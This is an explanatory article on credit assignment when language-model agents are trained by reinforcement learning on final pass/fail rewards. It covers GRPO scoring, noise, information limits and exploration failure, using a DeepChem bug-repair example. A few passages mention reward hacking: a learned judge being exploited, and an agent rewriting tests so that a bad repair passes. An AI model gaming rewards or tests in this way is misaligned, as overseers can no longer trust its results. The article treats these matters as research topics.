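# Learning intermediate actions from final-outcome rewards in long-horizon reinforcement learning

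## How a model is trained on the final result alone

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that behaviour which earned more reward becomes more likely. Developers of large language models use it to improve their models at mathematics, programming and operating software. Often the only reward comes at the end of an attempt, from a program that checks the final result. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes out a chain of reasoning as a sequence of actions, and a deterministic checker that gives feedback on the answer. The reasoning itself is not scored. This hardly matters for a short sum, but an agent repairing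 code may make hundreds of decisions before the check, and the same final reward is used to train all of them.

### The model, the task and the vocabulary

Before reinforcement learning, a model is pre-trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that one model was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a good deal of mathematics and code. A model pre-trained at that scale can already produce plausible attempts at a problem, so reinforcement learning has something to select from. The base model is the model at the start of a given round of reinforcement learning, and it has sometimes had further training since pre-training. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues took an open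 model that already followed instructions, trained it to imitate 6,548 of its own successful software repairs, and only then started reinforcement learning.

One of their tasks is to fix a bug in DeepChem, a Python library for machine learning in chemistry. After a user replaced part of a dataset, the function that reports the dataset's size still returned the old number, ten rows instead of nine. The reference repair adds a single line. Suppose a coding agent (a language model that can operate a computer) takes 60 turns to find a repair. At each turn it writes its reasoning and one command, which might search for a word, open a file or replace a few lines, and the computer returns the output. When the agent submits its work, the repaired code is run against tests the agent has never seen. The test for this bug builds a ten-row dataset, removes a row and checks that the reported size is nine.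 The reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.

The whole sequence of commands and replies is a trajectory, usually written τ. Each command, with the reasoning before it, is a step. It is also a turn, because the environment replies to it. The state is the situation in which the agent acts, and the action is what it does there. The policy, written $\pi_\theta$, is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in every state. Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

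Two further terms concern how well things are going. The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the reward that the policy can expect on average if it carries on from there in its usual way. With a reward of 0 or 1, that is simply its chance of passing the tests. The action-value, $Q(s,a)$, is the same expectation once the agent has taken a particular action $a$. The difference between them is the advantage:

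$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Suppose that at turn 12 the agent has a 30% chance of eventually passing, and that opening the file with the faulty function raises this to 45%. That command has an advantage of 0.15, while opening an irrelevant file might have an advantage slightly below zero. The advantage also depends on the policy. A stronger agent would nearly always open the right file at this point, so its chance of passing already reflects that move, and the same command has an advantage close to zero. Nobody observes these quantities during training. The trainer has only the text of the 60 turns and a final reward of 0 or 1. Working out how much each step contributed to that result is the problem of credit assignment.

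### Rewarding the result or the steps

An outcome reward is given once, at the end of a trajectory, for the final result alone, while a process reward is given for individual steps. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares nearly the simplest possible versions of the two on mathematics problems with a small model. Its outcome reward is binary and depends only on the final number, and its process reward is the proportion of steps that are correct. In the DeepChem example, a process reward might credit the agent at turn 12 for opening the right file, whatever happened later. This requires some way to judge that the file was the right one, such as a person, a rule, or a process reward model (PRM), which is a model trained to score steps.

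Outcome rewards are appealing largely because trainers don't have to make that decision. Comparing an answer with a stored answer takes very little computation, and software projects already come with tests, so trainers can collect checkable tasks in bulk. Golubev and colleagues began with 21,336 such tasks from about 3,400 code repositories. An automatic check is also harder to fool than a learned judge. DeepSeek declined to use neural reward models of either kind for reasoning tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking (earning reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task) in large-scale training. A learned judge makes mistakes, and a policy trained against it for long enough tends to exploit them. Retraining the judge takes computing power and complicates training. According to *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025), after DeepSeek's success most research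 on RLVR relied on rule-based outcome rewards alone, and interest in process rewards declined.

Checks on the final result can still be unreliable or fooled. Golubev and colleagues had to run each task's tests 50 times to remove those that gave inconsistent results, and this and their other filters left only 7,249 tasks. Their instructions also forbid the agent, in capital letters, to modify the existing tests. *DeepSeek-R1* says its developers did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluation was slow, and that a dependable checker is difficult to build for tasks such as writing.

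### How the reward changes the model

The basic method is the policy gradient. In its oldest form, REINFORCE, the update follows this direction:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

$J(\theta)$ is the average reward that the policy earns, and $\nabla_\theta J(\theta)$ is the direction in which changing the parameters raises that average fastest. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over trajectories sampled from the policy. $T$ is the number of steps, $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, and $s_t$ is the state in which the agent took it. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction of parameter change that makes this action more likely in this state, and the final reward $R(\tau)$ multiplies it.

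The trainer lets the agent run, checks the result, and makes every action the agent took more likely, in proportion to the reward. If the repair passes, all 60 turns become more likely, including the 20 spent in the wrong file. If it fails, the reward is zero and the model doesn't change. Trainers usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from each run's reward. The actions in a failed run then become less likely, and individual updates vary less, while the expected direction of the update stays the same.

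Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which came out with *DeepSeekMath* (2024), gets its baseline by having the model attempt the same task several times. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate the value of each state. That network is usually about as large as the policy, and its job is especially hard when the only reward comes at the end. GRPO does without it. For a group of $G$ trajectories with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of trajectory $i$ is

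$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread around their mean. This $A_i$ takes the place of $R(\tau)$ in the update, and every token that the model wrote in trajectory $i$ receives it.

Golubev and colleagues sampled ten trajectories per task. For a group of ten with rewards of 0 or 1, the formula gives the following values.

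| Trajectories that pass, out of 10 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.00 | −0.33 |
| 2 | +2.00 | −0.50 |
| 5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 9 | +0.33 | −3.00 |

A rare success or a rare failure therefore has a large effect on the model's update. If all ten trajectories pass or all fail, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. Golubev and colleagues drop such groups.

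The word "advantage" now has two meanings. In the earlier sense, it measures one action in one state, and opening the right file at turn 12 had an advantage of 0.15. GRPO's advantage compares an entire attempt with other attempts at the same task. If two of the ten attempts pass, the command at turn 12 gets +2 or −0.5 depending on how the other 59 turns went. A token's GRPO advantage is therefore a very noisy measure of what that token contributed. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO for process rewards, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and the steps after it.

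Practical systems add to this basic method. GRPO limits how much one update can change the probability of anything the model wrote, and DeepSeek's version also penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. Golubev and colleagues subtracted a penalty for long trajectories from the test result. Like the test result, this penalty is applied at the end and isn't tied to any particular turn. With the settings of their second training stage, a successful repair that took 60 turns would have earned about 0.29 instead of 1.

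### DeepSeek-R1

It was unclear whether rewarding only the final result could produce elaborate reasoning until January 2025, when DeepSeek published results for an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to its pre-trained model, without first training it to imitate worked solutions. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final result and one for putting the reasoning and the answer between the prescribed markers. Neither part depended on what the reasoning contained. Training used GRPO with 16 attempts per question and ran for 10,400 updates.

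Average accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses also grew much longer. The model increasingly went back over its work, tried alternatives and wrote "wait" before correcting itself, although no one had rewarded these habits directly. The natural explanation is that attempts containing these habits ended in the right answer more often.

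The outcome reward may not account for all of R1-Zero's improvement. Accuracy and response length both jumped at update 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. The pre-training text also included a substantial amount of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so the model had already been trained on reasoning of this kind. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese, which an outcome reward does not penalize as long as the answers are right. R1-Zero is still a cleaner demonstration of outcome-only training than the released model, DeepSeek-R1, for which the company added worked examples, a reward for keeping to one language (which slightly lowered performance) and, for general requests, learned reward models.

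### One long answer, or many turns

R1-Zero wrote one uninterrupted response to each question. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, treats each response as a series of token-level decisions. The state is the question plus the text written so far, which together contain everything that bears on the answer. The action is the next token, and adding it to the current state gives the new state.

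A coding agent makes decisions turn by turn and cannot see the whole state. Golubev and colleagues define the true state as the complete software environment, including its files, source code and running processes. The agent sees only its history, which consists of the task description and the commands and outputs so far. Two agents with identical histories could be working on computers that differ in some way neither has looked at, so the same command could succeed for one and fail for the other. Zhang points out that credit assignment also has two levels, since training must determine which turn mattered and which tokens within that turn mattered.

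The same update formula still applies, and $t$ can count turns or tokens, because the probability of a command is the product of the probabilities of its tokens and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO to whole trajectories of interaction in puzzles and a simulated web shop, with at most five turns each. Golubev and colleagues used a similar method on real software, with a limit of 80 turns. Their model solved 11% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software bugs, before any of their training, about 20% after the imitation stage, and 39% after reinforcement learning.

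The two settings differ greatly in length. For competition mathematics, Zhang gives an average of about 23,000 tokens per problem, which is the figure for the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. VentureBeat reported 12,000 for the previous version. For one software-engineering setup, Zhang gives about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

Agents' trajectories have been getting longer. In *SWE-agent* (2024), an early coding agent, GPT-4 took about 15 turns on average for the bugs it fixed. *TurnCost* (2026) sampled 600 published trajectories from four combinations of model and software, whose typical lengths were 60, 71, 97 and 134 turns. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the median was around 40 turns for a model with 30 billion parameters and a little over 70 for one with 550 billion. These counts give only a rough measure of the growth because they cover different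 tasks and the 2024 figure excludes failures, but 60 turns is now an ordinary length. One of the longest runs in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), where a simulated user keeps asking for changes, took more than 1,000 steps.

Training on the final result alone raises two questions. The first is what a model can learn about earlier steps from a single reward at the end, including whether turn 12 is ever credited correctly, how many attempts that takes, and what happens when almost no attempt succeeds. The second is whether norms the model learned beforehand still affect what the agent does after this training, if breaking them would earn the reward. For example, a model that has read a large part of what programmers have written presumably has some internal encoding of the norm against rewriting tests to make a bad repair pass. Such an encoding is a normative representation, and a model can have one without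 acting on it.

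## What one final reward says about each step

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, wrote in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this line to define its subject. The line also fits the DeepChem repair, in which the agent took 60 turns and received one reward at the end. Whether the agent can learn anything about turn 12 from that reward depends partly on the meaning of "credit", a word researchers use for several different quantities.

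### Cause, prediction and score

A step's causal contribution is the difference it makes to the outcome. Zhang defines it by comparing two versions of the same run:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau^{a}) - R(\tau^{a'})\right]$$

An action's contribution is the difference in pass rate between two versions of a run that start from the same state. One version keeps the action $a$ that the agent actually took, and the other replaces it with an alternative $a'$. The same policy then finishes both versions, and the same checker grades them. The contribution depends on which alternative is used. If opening the right file at turn 12 leads to a pass 45% of the time and opening the change log leads to one 25% of the time, the contribution relative to the change log is 0.20. If the alternative is whatever the agent would usually do at that point, the contribution is the advantage, which was 0.15 in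 the earlier example.

A step's predictive value is how much observing it helps predict the outcome. Suppose a coding agent writes a confident summary of its repair mostly when the repair works. The summary has high predictive value because an observer who sees it can reasonably expect the tests to pass, but its causal contribution is zero because deleting it wouldn't change any test result.

The training score is the number the algorithm multiplies a step's update by. In GRPO, for example, it is the "advantage", which is the same for every token in a run.

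*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a case where an action can get credit for a reward it did not affect. An agent picks one of two branches and then a final action, both at random. On the "skill" branch, one final action always earns a reward of 1 and the other always earns 0. On the "luck" branch, a coin toss decides the reward, whatever the final action. Winning runs on both branches end with the same reward, so an algorithm that scores whole runs gives their final actions the same score. Yet the winning run's final action has an advantage of 0.5 on the skill branch and zero on the luck branch.

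When the agent acts at random, both branches give an average reward of 0.5, so choosing the skill branch has an advantage of zero. Li and colleagues count this as a defect, since an agent could get the reward every time on the skill branch. But if the agent learns the winning final action, the skill branch becomes worth 1 and choosing it has a positive advantage. The advantage measures what a step contributes given how the agent currently plays the rest of the run, so a good early step may get no credit until the agent improves at later steps.

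### One group of eight

Suppose the agent attempts the DeepChem repair eight times and two attempts pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. GRPO then gives every token in a passing run a score of

$$\frac{1 - 0.25}{0.433} = +1.73$$

and every token in a failing run a score of

$$\frac{0 - 0.25}{0.433} = -0.58$$

For a pass rate $p$, *SPPO* (2026) gives the general values as $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$.

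One of the failing runs opens the right file at turn 12 and finds the faulty function, but edits the wrong line at turn 41. Opening the file was a good move, but it still gets −0.58. One of the passing runs spends turns 20 to 35 reading code for drawing charts. Each of these useless turns gets +1.73, the same as the edit that fixed the bug.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two causes of this. The trainer uses a single final reward as the value of every action in the run, and it compares that reward with the average reward from the start of the task, even for actions near the end. By turn 55 of a passing run, the agent may have made the repair and have a 95% chance of passing. A fair comparison at that point would subtract 0.95 from the reward of 1, leaving a credit of 0.05. GRPO subtracts the group's mean of 0.25 instead,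 which leaves 0.75 before normalisation.

These individual errors go in different directions. Suppose that four of the eight runs list the contents of the documentation folder, which has no effect on the outcome. Those four runs might happen to include both passes, one pass or neither.

| Passing runs among the four | Chance | Average score of the useless command |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | +0.58 |
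| 1 | 57% | 0 |
| 0 | 21% | −0.58 |

In more than four groups out of ten, the useless command looks either helpful or harmful. A command that mattered could get the same +0.58, so nobody could tell the two apart from this group alone. But over many groups, the useless command's score averages zero.

### Why this is noise and not bias

An estimate is biased if it stays wrong however much data goes into it, and noisy if it is wrong in individual cases but right on average. The basic policy gradient is noisy and unbiased. To see why, take one state $s$ and average the update over the actions the agent might choose there. Because $\pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ equals $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$, the average is

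$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s) = \sum_a Q(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

If the choice makes no difference, $Q(s,a)$ is the same for every action and can be factored out of the sum, leaving the change in the total probability of all actions. That total is always 1, so the average update is zero. If the choice does matter, we can subtract $V(s)$ from every $Q(s,a)$ by the same argument without changing the average update, which leaves the true advantage of each action. Weighting all 60 turns by the final reward therefore gives, on average, the same update as weighting each turn by its true advantage. This also answers part of the objection from Tan and colleagues, because a baseline that ignores the agent's progress adds noise to the update but doesn't bias it.

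Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, extend the result for irrelevant steps to GRPO's group score. They call a state routine if the final reward has the same distribution whichever of its usual actions the agent takes. For example, a coding agent that has decided to look at the failing tests can run the full suite, run one test or read a saved log with nearly the same chance of success. They prove that the expected update at a routine state is zero. A perfect critic (a model that estimates the value of each state) would score such a step at zero every time. With GRPO, the update is zero only on average, so any one run still makes the chosen action more or less likely.

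Those pushes accumulate over a run, and Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) show in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that when the final reward lies between 0 and 1, the variance of the update from one run grows at most in proportion to the number of actions. Zhang concludes that with 100 turns the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse than with one, though a hundredfold increase in variance is only a tenfold increase in standard deviation. Pernot and Retault argue that decision density, $\rho$, matters rather than length. This is the fraction of turns at which the choice affects the outcome. They compare GRPO's signal-to-noise ratio with that of a method that scores each turn using a perfect critic, and find that the critic's lead grows in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\rho}$. If only 6 of 60 turns matter, this factor is about 3.2 times what it would be if all 60 did.

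A test of this used an artificial maze where a small model had to choose the right door at a few points, with a varying number of meaningless choices in between. The perfect critic's signal-to-noise ratio was 17.4 times GRPO's when one choice in every 51 was meaningful, and 2.3 times GRPO's when there were no meaningless choices. The effect on learning was much smaller. In the maze with the most meaningless choices, training on whole-run scores took about twice as many steps to reach the target as training with the perfect critic, not counting the extra runs needed to estimate the critic's values. The study did not measure $\rho$ for a real language-model agent, and real turns are seldom entirely routine.

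If noise is the main problem, larger batches should fix it, and Wei and colleagues tested this. They approximate how closely an update points in the right direction as

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

where a value of 1 is perfect alignment, $B$ is the number of runs in the batch, and $\nu$ measures the noise relative to the signal. The remaining term, $c$, is the alignment that the method would reach with unlimited runs. More runs overcome noise, but they cannot raise $c$, which is lower for a method that relies on an inaccurate critic.

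Their results mostly fit this account. On short mathematics problems, PPO, which uses a critic, led when batches were small, and GRPO caught up by 256 to 1,024 runs per update, depending on how heavily PPO relied on its critic. For agents working in a computer terminal for up to 64 turns, PPO still led at 512 runs per update and the two methods were level at 2,048, though each of these comparisons used only one training run per setting. GRPO can also need far larger batches. On a simulated running robot with 200 actions per attempt, it was still behind two of the three versions of PPO at 65,536 runs per update.

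### Where GRPO departs from the ideal

GRPO modifies the basic policy gradient, and some of its changes matter more than others. Subtracting the group mean is nearly harmless. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that including each run's own reward in that mean multiplies the expected update by $(G-1)/G$, where $G$ is the number of runs in the group. For a group of eight, the factor is 7/8, which a slightly higher learning rate offsets.

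*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves a bias only for mixed groups, which contain both passes and failures, and does not claim that the mean is biased across all groups. On a task with a true pass rate of 5%, any mixed group of eight has a mean pass rate of at least 12.5%, so the trainer subtracts too much from the reward for each success.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, identify dividing by the standard deviation as the only part of the group score that changes the objective. With rewards of 0 and 1 and large groups, GRPO optimizes the arcsine of $\sqrt{p}$ instead of a task's pass rate $p$, according to Davis and Recht (2025) in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*. The arcsine rises with $p$, so the expected update from each task still points towards a higher pass rate on that task.

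Each task's weight becomes proportional to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the model's pass rate on that task. A task that the model passes 5% of the time gets 2.3 times the weight of one it passes half the time. In groups of eight attempts, the gap is smaller because most groups on the harder task contain no success. Bay and Yearick's figures imply a ratio of about 1.3 for these groups.

This weighting matters for habits that affect many tasks. Reading widely before editing might help on hard repairs but use up the turn limit on easy ones, and GRPO could weigh these effects differently from the basic method. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues find a related bias in updates to opening tokens shared by several responses, in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*.

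The original GRPO objective also divides each run's update by the run's length, which does undermine the argument about useless steps. Suppose the agent has made an unrecoverable mistake by turn 30. If it submits immediately, the penalty of −0.58 is spread over 30 turns. If it continues for another 30 turns, each turn gets half as much of the penalty, so training favours the extra turns even though they have no effect on the outcome. Pernot and Retault's proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes a score that depends only on final rewards.

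Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that this bias explains part of the growth in response length that others had taken as a sign of better reasoning. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, drops both divisions, and in their experiments it stopped incorrect responses from getting steadily longer. They found the same division by length in every open-source PPO implementation they examined.

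### How many runs it takes

A rough calculation shows what the noise costs. Suppose that at some point half of $n$ runs take one action and half take another, and that about half of all runs succeed. A single pass-or-fail result then has a variance of 0.25, so the success rate in each half has a variance of $0.25/(n/2) = 0.5/n$. The difference between the two rates has a variance of $1/n$ and a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n}$. For a true difference $D$ to equal two standard errors,

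$$n = \frac{4}{D^2}$$

| Difference in success rate | Runs needed | Groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100 | 13 |
| 0.10 | 400 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 1,600 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 40,000 | 5,000 |

Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. Wei and colleagues also use two standard errors as their threshold for calling one method better than another, but it is lenient here. With exactly this many runs, random variation would leave the difference below the threshold about half the time, and detecting it four times out of five takes roughly $8/D^2$ runs. Rare actions need more runs too: if only 5% of runs take the action, a difference of 0.10 needs about 2,100 runs instead of 400.

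Training doesn't conduct a separate experiment for each of an agent's 60 decisions per run. Every run provides evidence about all the steps in it, and the model uses the same parameters for every task. Golubev and colleagues had 7,249 usable tasks and sampled ten attempts at each, so one pass would produce 72,490 runs. If a choice came up in every task, such as whether to read the failing test before editing, those runs would be enough to detect a difference of less than one percentage point. A choice that came up in only one task would get only ten runs, and the smallest detectable difference would be about 63 points.

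The arithmetic doesn't account for changes in the model during training, but it suggests that a model learns general habits from a final reward far more easily than it learns the right move in one particular situation.

### At most one bit

There is also a limit on how much any algorithm could learn from a final result. The information in a pass-or-fail reward, measured in bits, is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

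where $p$ is the chance of passing. It peaks at one bit, when half the runs pass. At the 25% pass rate in the worked group it is 0.81 bits per run, a figure that *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) also gives. When 1% of runs succeed it is 0.08 bits, because an observer already expects a failure and is nearly always right. It then takes about 12 runs to supply a single bit, and a GRPO group in which every run fails contributes nothing to the update.

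Identifying one decisive turn among 60 equally likely candidates takes $\log_2 60$, or about 5.9 bits of information. So even if a single turn determined the outcome, the result of one run could not identify it.

Training on correct answers provides much more information than a final reward does. As *bits per sample* points out, a learner shown the right answer gains $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability that it would have guessed that answer. If $p$ is 1%, it gains 6.6 bits. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that pre-training still provides a few bits per token once it is well under way. Reinforcement learning may produce a single reward after hundreds of thousands of tokens, which is why *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) asks how it works at all.

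Part of the answer is probably that some bits are more useful than others. The final reward depends only on whether a repair works, while much of the information in ordinary text concerns wording that has no bearing on that. The base model also produces some successful attempts already, so the reward has to select among existing behaviours rather than describe a new one. At a 20% pass rate, the 72,490 runs in the earlier calculation would supply at most about 52,000 bits, or 6.5 kilobytes. That is only a couple of pages of plain text, but it could still be enough to strengthen many behaviours.

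The one-bit limit also comes partly from how the reward is designed. *VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a flight-booking task whose checker separately tests whether the booking went through, whether the route is right and whether the price is within budget. Those three results could carry up to three bits, but ordinary outcome training combines them into one number before they reach the learning algorithm.

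### Going back and trying something else

The most direct way to measure a step's causal contribution is to restore the state before it and try another action. The experimenter runs the original action and an alternative from that same state, then lets the same policy finish both runs under the same checker and the same sources of randomness. Zhang proves that, under stated conditions, the difference in reward averaged over many repetitions is an unbiased estimate of the original action's effect relative to that alternative.

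For turn 12, this would mean saving a copy of the agent's computer just before the command and restarting from it repeatedly. Detecting an effect of 0.10 takes 400 continuations by the $4/D^2$ rule. Testing all 60 turns in one run of one task would take 24,000.

Restoring the state is also difficult because feeding the transcript back into the model restores the text but not the files or running processes, and it may not reproduce the model's exact internal state. Zhang recommends running supposedly identical branches several times to measure how much they differ.

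Without reruns, a log of what the agent saw, did and earned may not be enough to tell even whether a step helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with two imaginary worlds that produce the same log. In a version adapted to a coding agent, a coin toss decides whether the computer's cache, a store of previously computed files, is out of date. The log doesn't record whether it is. The agent clears the cache whenever it is out of date and leaves it alone otherwise, and every run passes. The worlds differ only in what would have happened if the agent had done the opposite.

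| Cache | What the agent does | Result | Opposite action, world 1 | Opposite action, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of date | Clears it | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Up to date | Leaves it | Pass | Pass | Fail |

In world 1, clearing the cache always leads to a pass and leaving it does so half the time, so clearing has an average effect of +1/2. In world 2, leaving the cache always leads to a pass and clearing it does so half the time, so the effect is −1/2. Both worlds produce the same logs. Half the runs clear the cache, half don't, and all of them pass, so collecting more logs would not help tell the worlds apart.

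The earlier result that the policy gradient is right on average still holds. In Zhang's example, something missing from the log determines what the agent does. In ordinary outcome training, the agent chooses its action using a random draw and the text in front of it, which the trainer also has. Like the coin toss in a clinical trial, the draw is unrelated to hidden facts about the computer, so those facts cannot systematically favour one action. The problem arises when the log omits something that influenced the choice, such as what a human expert knew while demonstrating a repair, or another model's private reasoning.

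Even with complete logs, comparing actions is difficult in practice. By turn 12, hardly any two runs contain exactly the same text, so the agent almost never takes different actions after identical histories. Methods that estimate step credit must either create such comparisons by rerunning or assume that certain situations are similar enough to compare. Zhang therefore treats scores from critics, process reward models and other judges as predictions, not measurements of a step's causal effect, until someone has checked them against actual continuations.

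## When success is too rare to learn from

The noise estimates so far assume that some attempts pass. If two runs in eight repair DeepChem, the problem is credit assignment, which means working out which turns produced the successes, and more runs help. If no run ever passes, the problem is exploration. Every GRPO score is then zero, so a better way of dividing the reward among the turns would make no difference.

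### How quickly success disappears

Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, its errors are independent, and a single error makes the run fail. A task of $T$ steps then has a pass rate of $p = 0.95^T$, and the probability that all eight runs in a group fail is $(1-p)^8$.

| Steps | Runs that succeed | Groups of eight with no success |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 3% |
| 60 | 4.6% | 69% |
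| 100 | 0.6% | 95% |
| 200 | 0.0035% | 99.97% |

Groups in which every run passes provide no signal either, so *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) gives the total share of wasted groups as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $G$ is the group size. At the pass rates in the table, $p^G$ is negligible.

An agent that takes the right action 95% of the time needs about 170 runs on average to get one success on a 100-step task, and about 28,500 on a 200-step task. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Yang, Cai et al., 2026) proves that, for a chain of $H$ steps with a probability $\varepsilon$ of taking the right action at each, the expected wait is at least $\varepsilon^{-H}/K$ groups of $K$ runs. The proof assumes that the model stays the same during the wait, but the paper notes that updates from other groups can still improve it. For example, if practice on shorter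 tasks raised the agent's reliability to 99% per step, it would pass 37% of the 100-step tasks, about the rate at which it previously passed 20-step ones.

Real agents can notice and undo mistakes, which makes long tasks easier than this arithmetic implies. But pass rates also vary from task to task, so more groups contain no success than the average pass rate implies. In *When Every Rollout Fails*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter model on 3,200 software-repair tasks, which they had sorted by whether this model or a stronger one solved them in an earlier attempt. The model solved 99.4% of the 342 easy tasks, 0.5% of the 1,087 medium ones and 0.2% of the 1,771 hard ones, or about 11% overall. If every task had an 11% pass rate, 40% of groups of eight would contain no success. With the separate rates for easy, medium and hard tasks, about 87% would contain no success,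 and only about 3% would contain both a pass and a failure.

GRPO still raised the solve rate to 10.9% on the medium tasks and 6.4% on the hard ones. What the model learned from a few informative groups probably carried over to tasks it had almost never solved.

Other measurements also find many wasted groups, though they are hard to compare. In a training run on MATH, a set of competition problems, *EP-GRPO* (2026) found no variation in reward at 58.77% of steps, counting groups in which every attempt passed as well as those in which every attempt failed. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups were wasted at the worst point of training. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found that a model with 4 billion parameters solved fewer than half the problems in a widely used mathematics set, even with 32 attempts at each.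 *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct attempt and the model's relative performance. But a weaker model would fail more problems anyway, so the correlation doesn't show that these groups hold training back.

### Learning long chains from short ones

A theorem about a small puzzle shows how easy tasks can make hard ones learnable. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives a model two separate chains of numbered points, for example 4→6→2→7 and 5→1→8→3. The model sees the links in no particular order and a starting point, and has to name the last point on the starting point's chain. From 6, the answer is 7. The model writes one point after another until it writes the end of either chain, and it earns a reward of 1 if that is the right end.

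Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer (the type of network behind most language models) of fixed depth can solve every such puzzle in a single step. A transformer with only one layer can solve them all by following the links one at a time. But the reward doesn't require this method, because a model that mostly wandered backwards along the right chain would also eventually reach the right end and earn almost the full reward.

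Ran-Milo and colleagues assume that pre-training has made the model slightly competent. At the start, it steps forward along a link more often than backward, by some fixed margin. It also has a fixed minimum chance of switching chains, so it hasn't already solved the puzzle.

Their positive result, Theorem 2, covers training sets in which a fraction $c$ of the puzzles start within a constant distance of the end, say three links, however long the chains are. After a training time of

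$$t = O\left(\frac{n^2}{c\,\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

where $n$ is the length of each chain, every step the model takes is a correct forward step with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. This holds from any starting point, including points farther from the end than any in the training set. Following a whole chain is more demanding, because errors compound. For that, $\varepsilon$ has to shrink roughly in proportion to $1/n$, which raises the bound to the order of $n^4$. That is still polynomial in the chain length. The theorem also requires all the other training puzzles to start far from the end, with none at intermediate distances, but the experiments suggest that this condition is unnecessary.

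Theorem 3 covers training sets with no easy puzzles, in which every starting point is more than a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end. For every training time

$$t < \varepsilon^2 e^{\kappa n}$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant that doesn't depend on $n$, the probability of any given behaviour differs by less than $\varepsilon$ from what it was before training. The model's behaviour therefore stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

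On a long walk, the untrained model eventually jumps to a distant point or to the other chain, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. Nearly every walk from a distant start includes such a jump, so the chance of a reward is close to one half, and a slightly stronger tendency to step forward barely changes it. When the model starts three links from the end, it often arrives before it jumps, so the same tendency raises the chance of a reward noticeably. Because the model uses the same parameters at every point on the chain, practice near the end also improves the long walks.

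Training fails in Theorem 3 because the model lacks successes that it reached by the right method. Noise isn't the cause, since the theorem assumes the trainer has the exact average update, as if from unlimited runs, and that average is itself exponentially small. Passes aren't scarce either. About half of the untrained model's attempts earn the reward, so more than 99% of groups of eight would contain both a pass and a failure. Where guesses often succeed, a model can therefore have an exploration problem despite a healthy pass rate.

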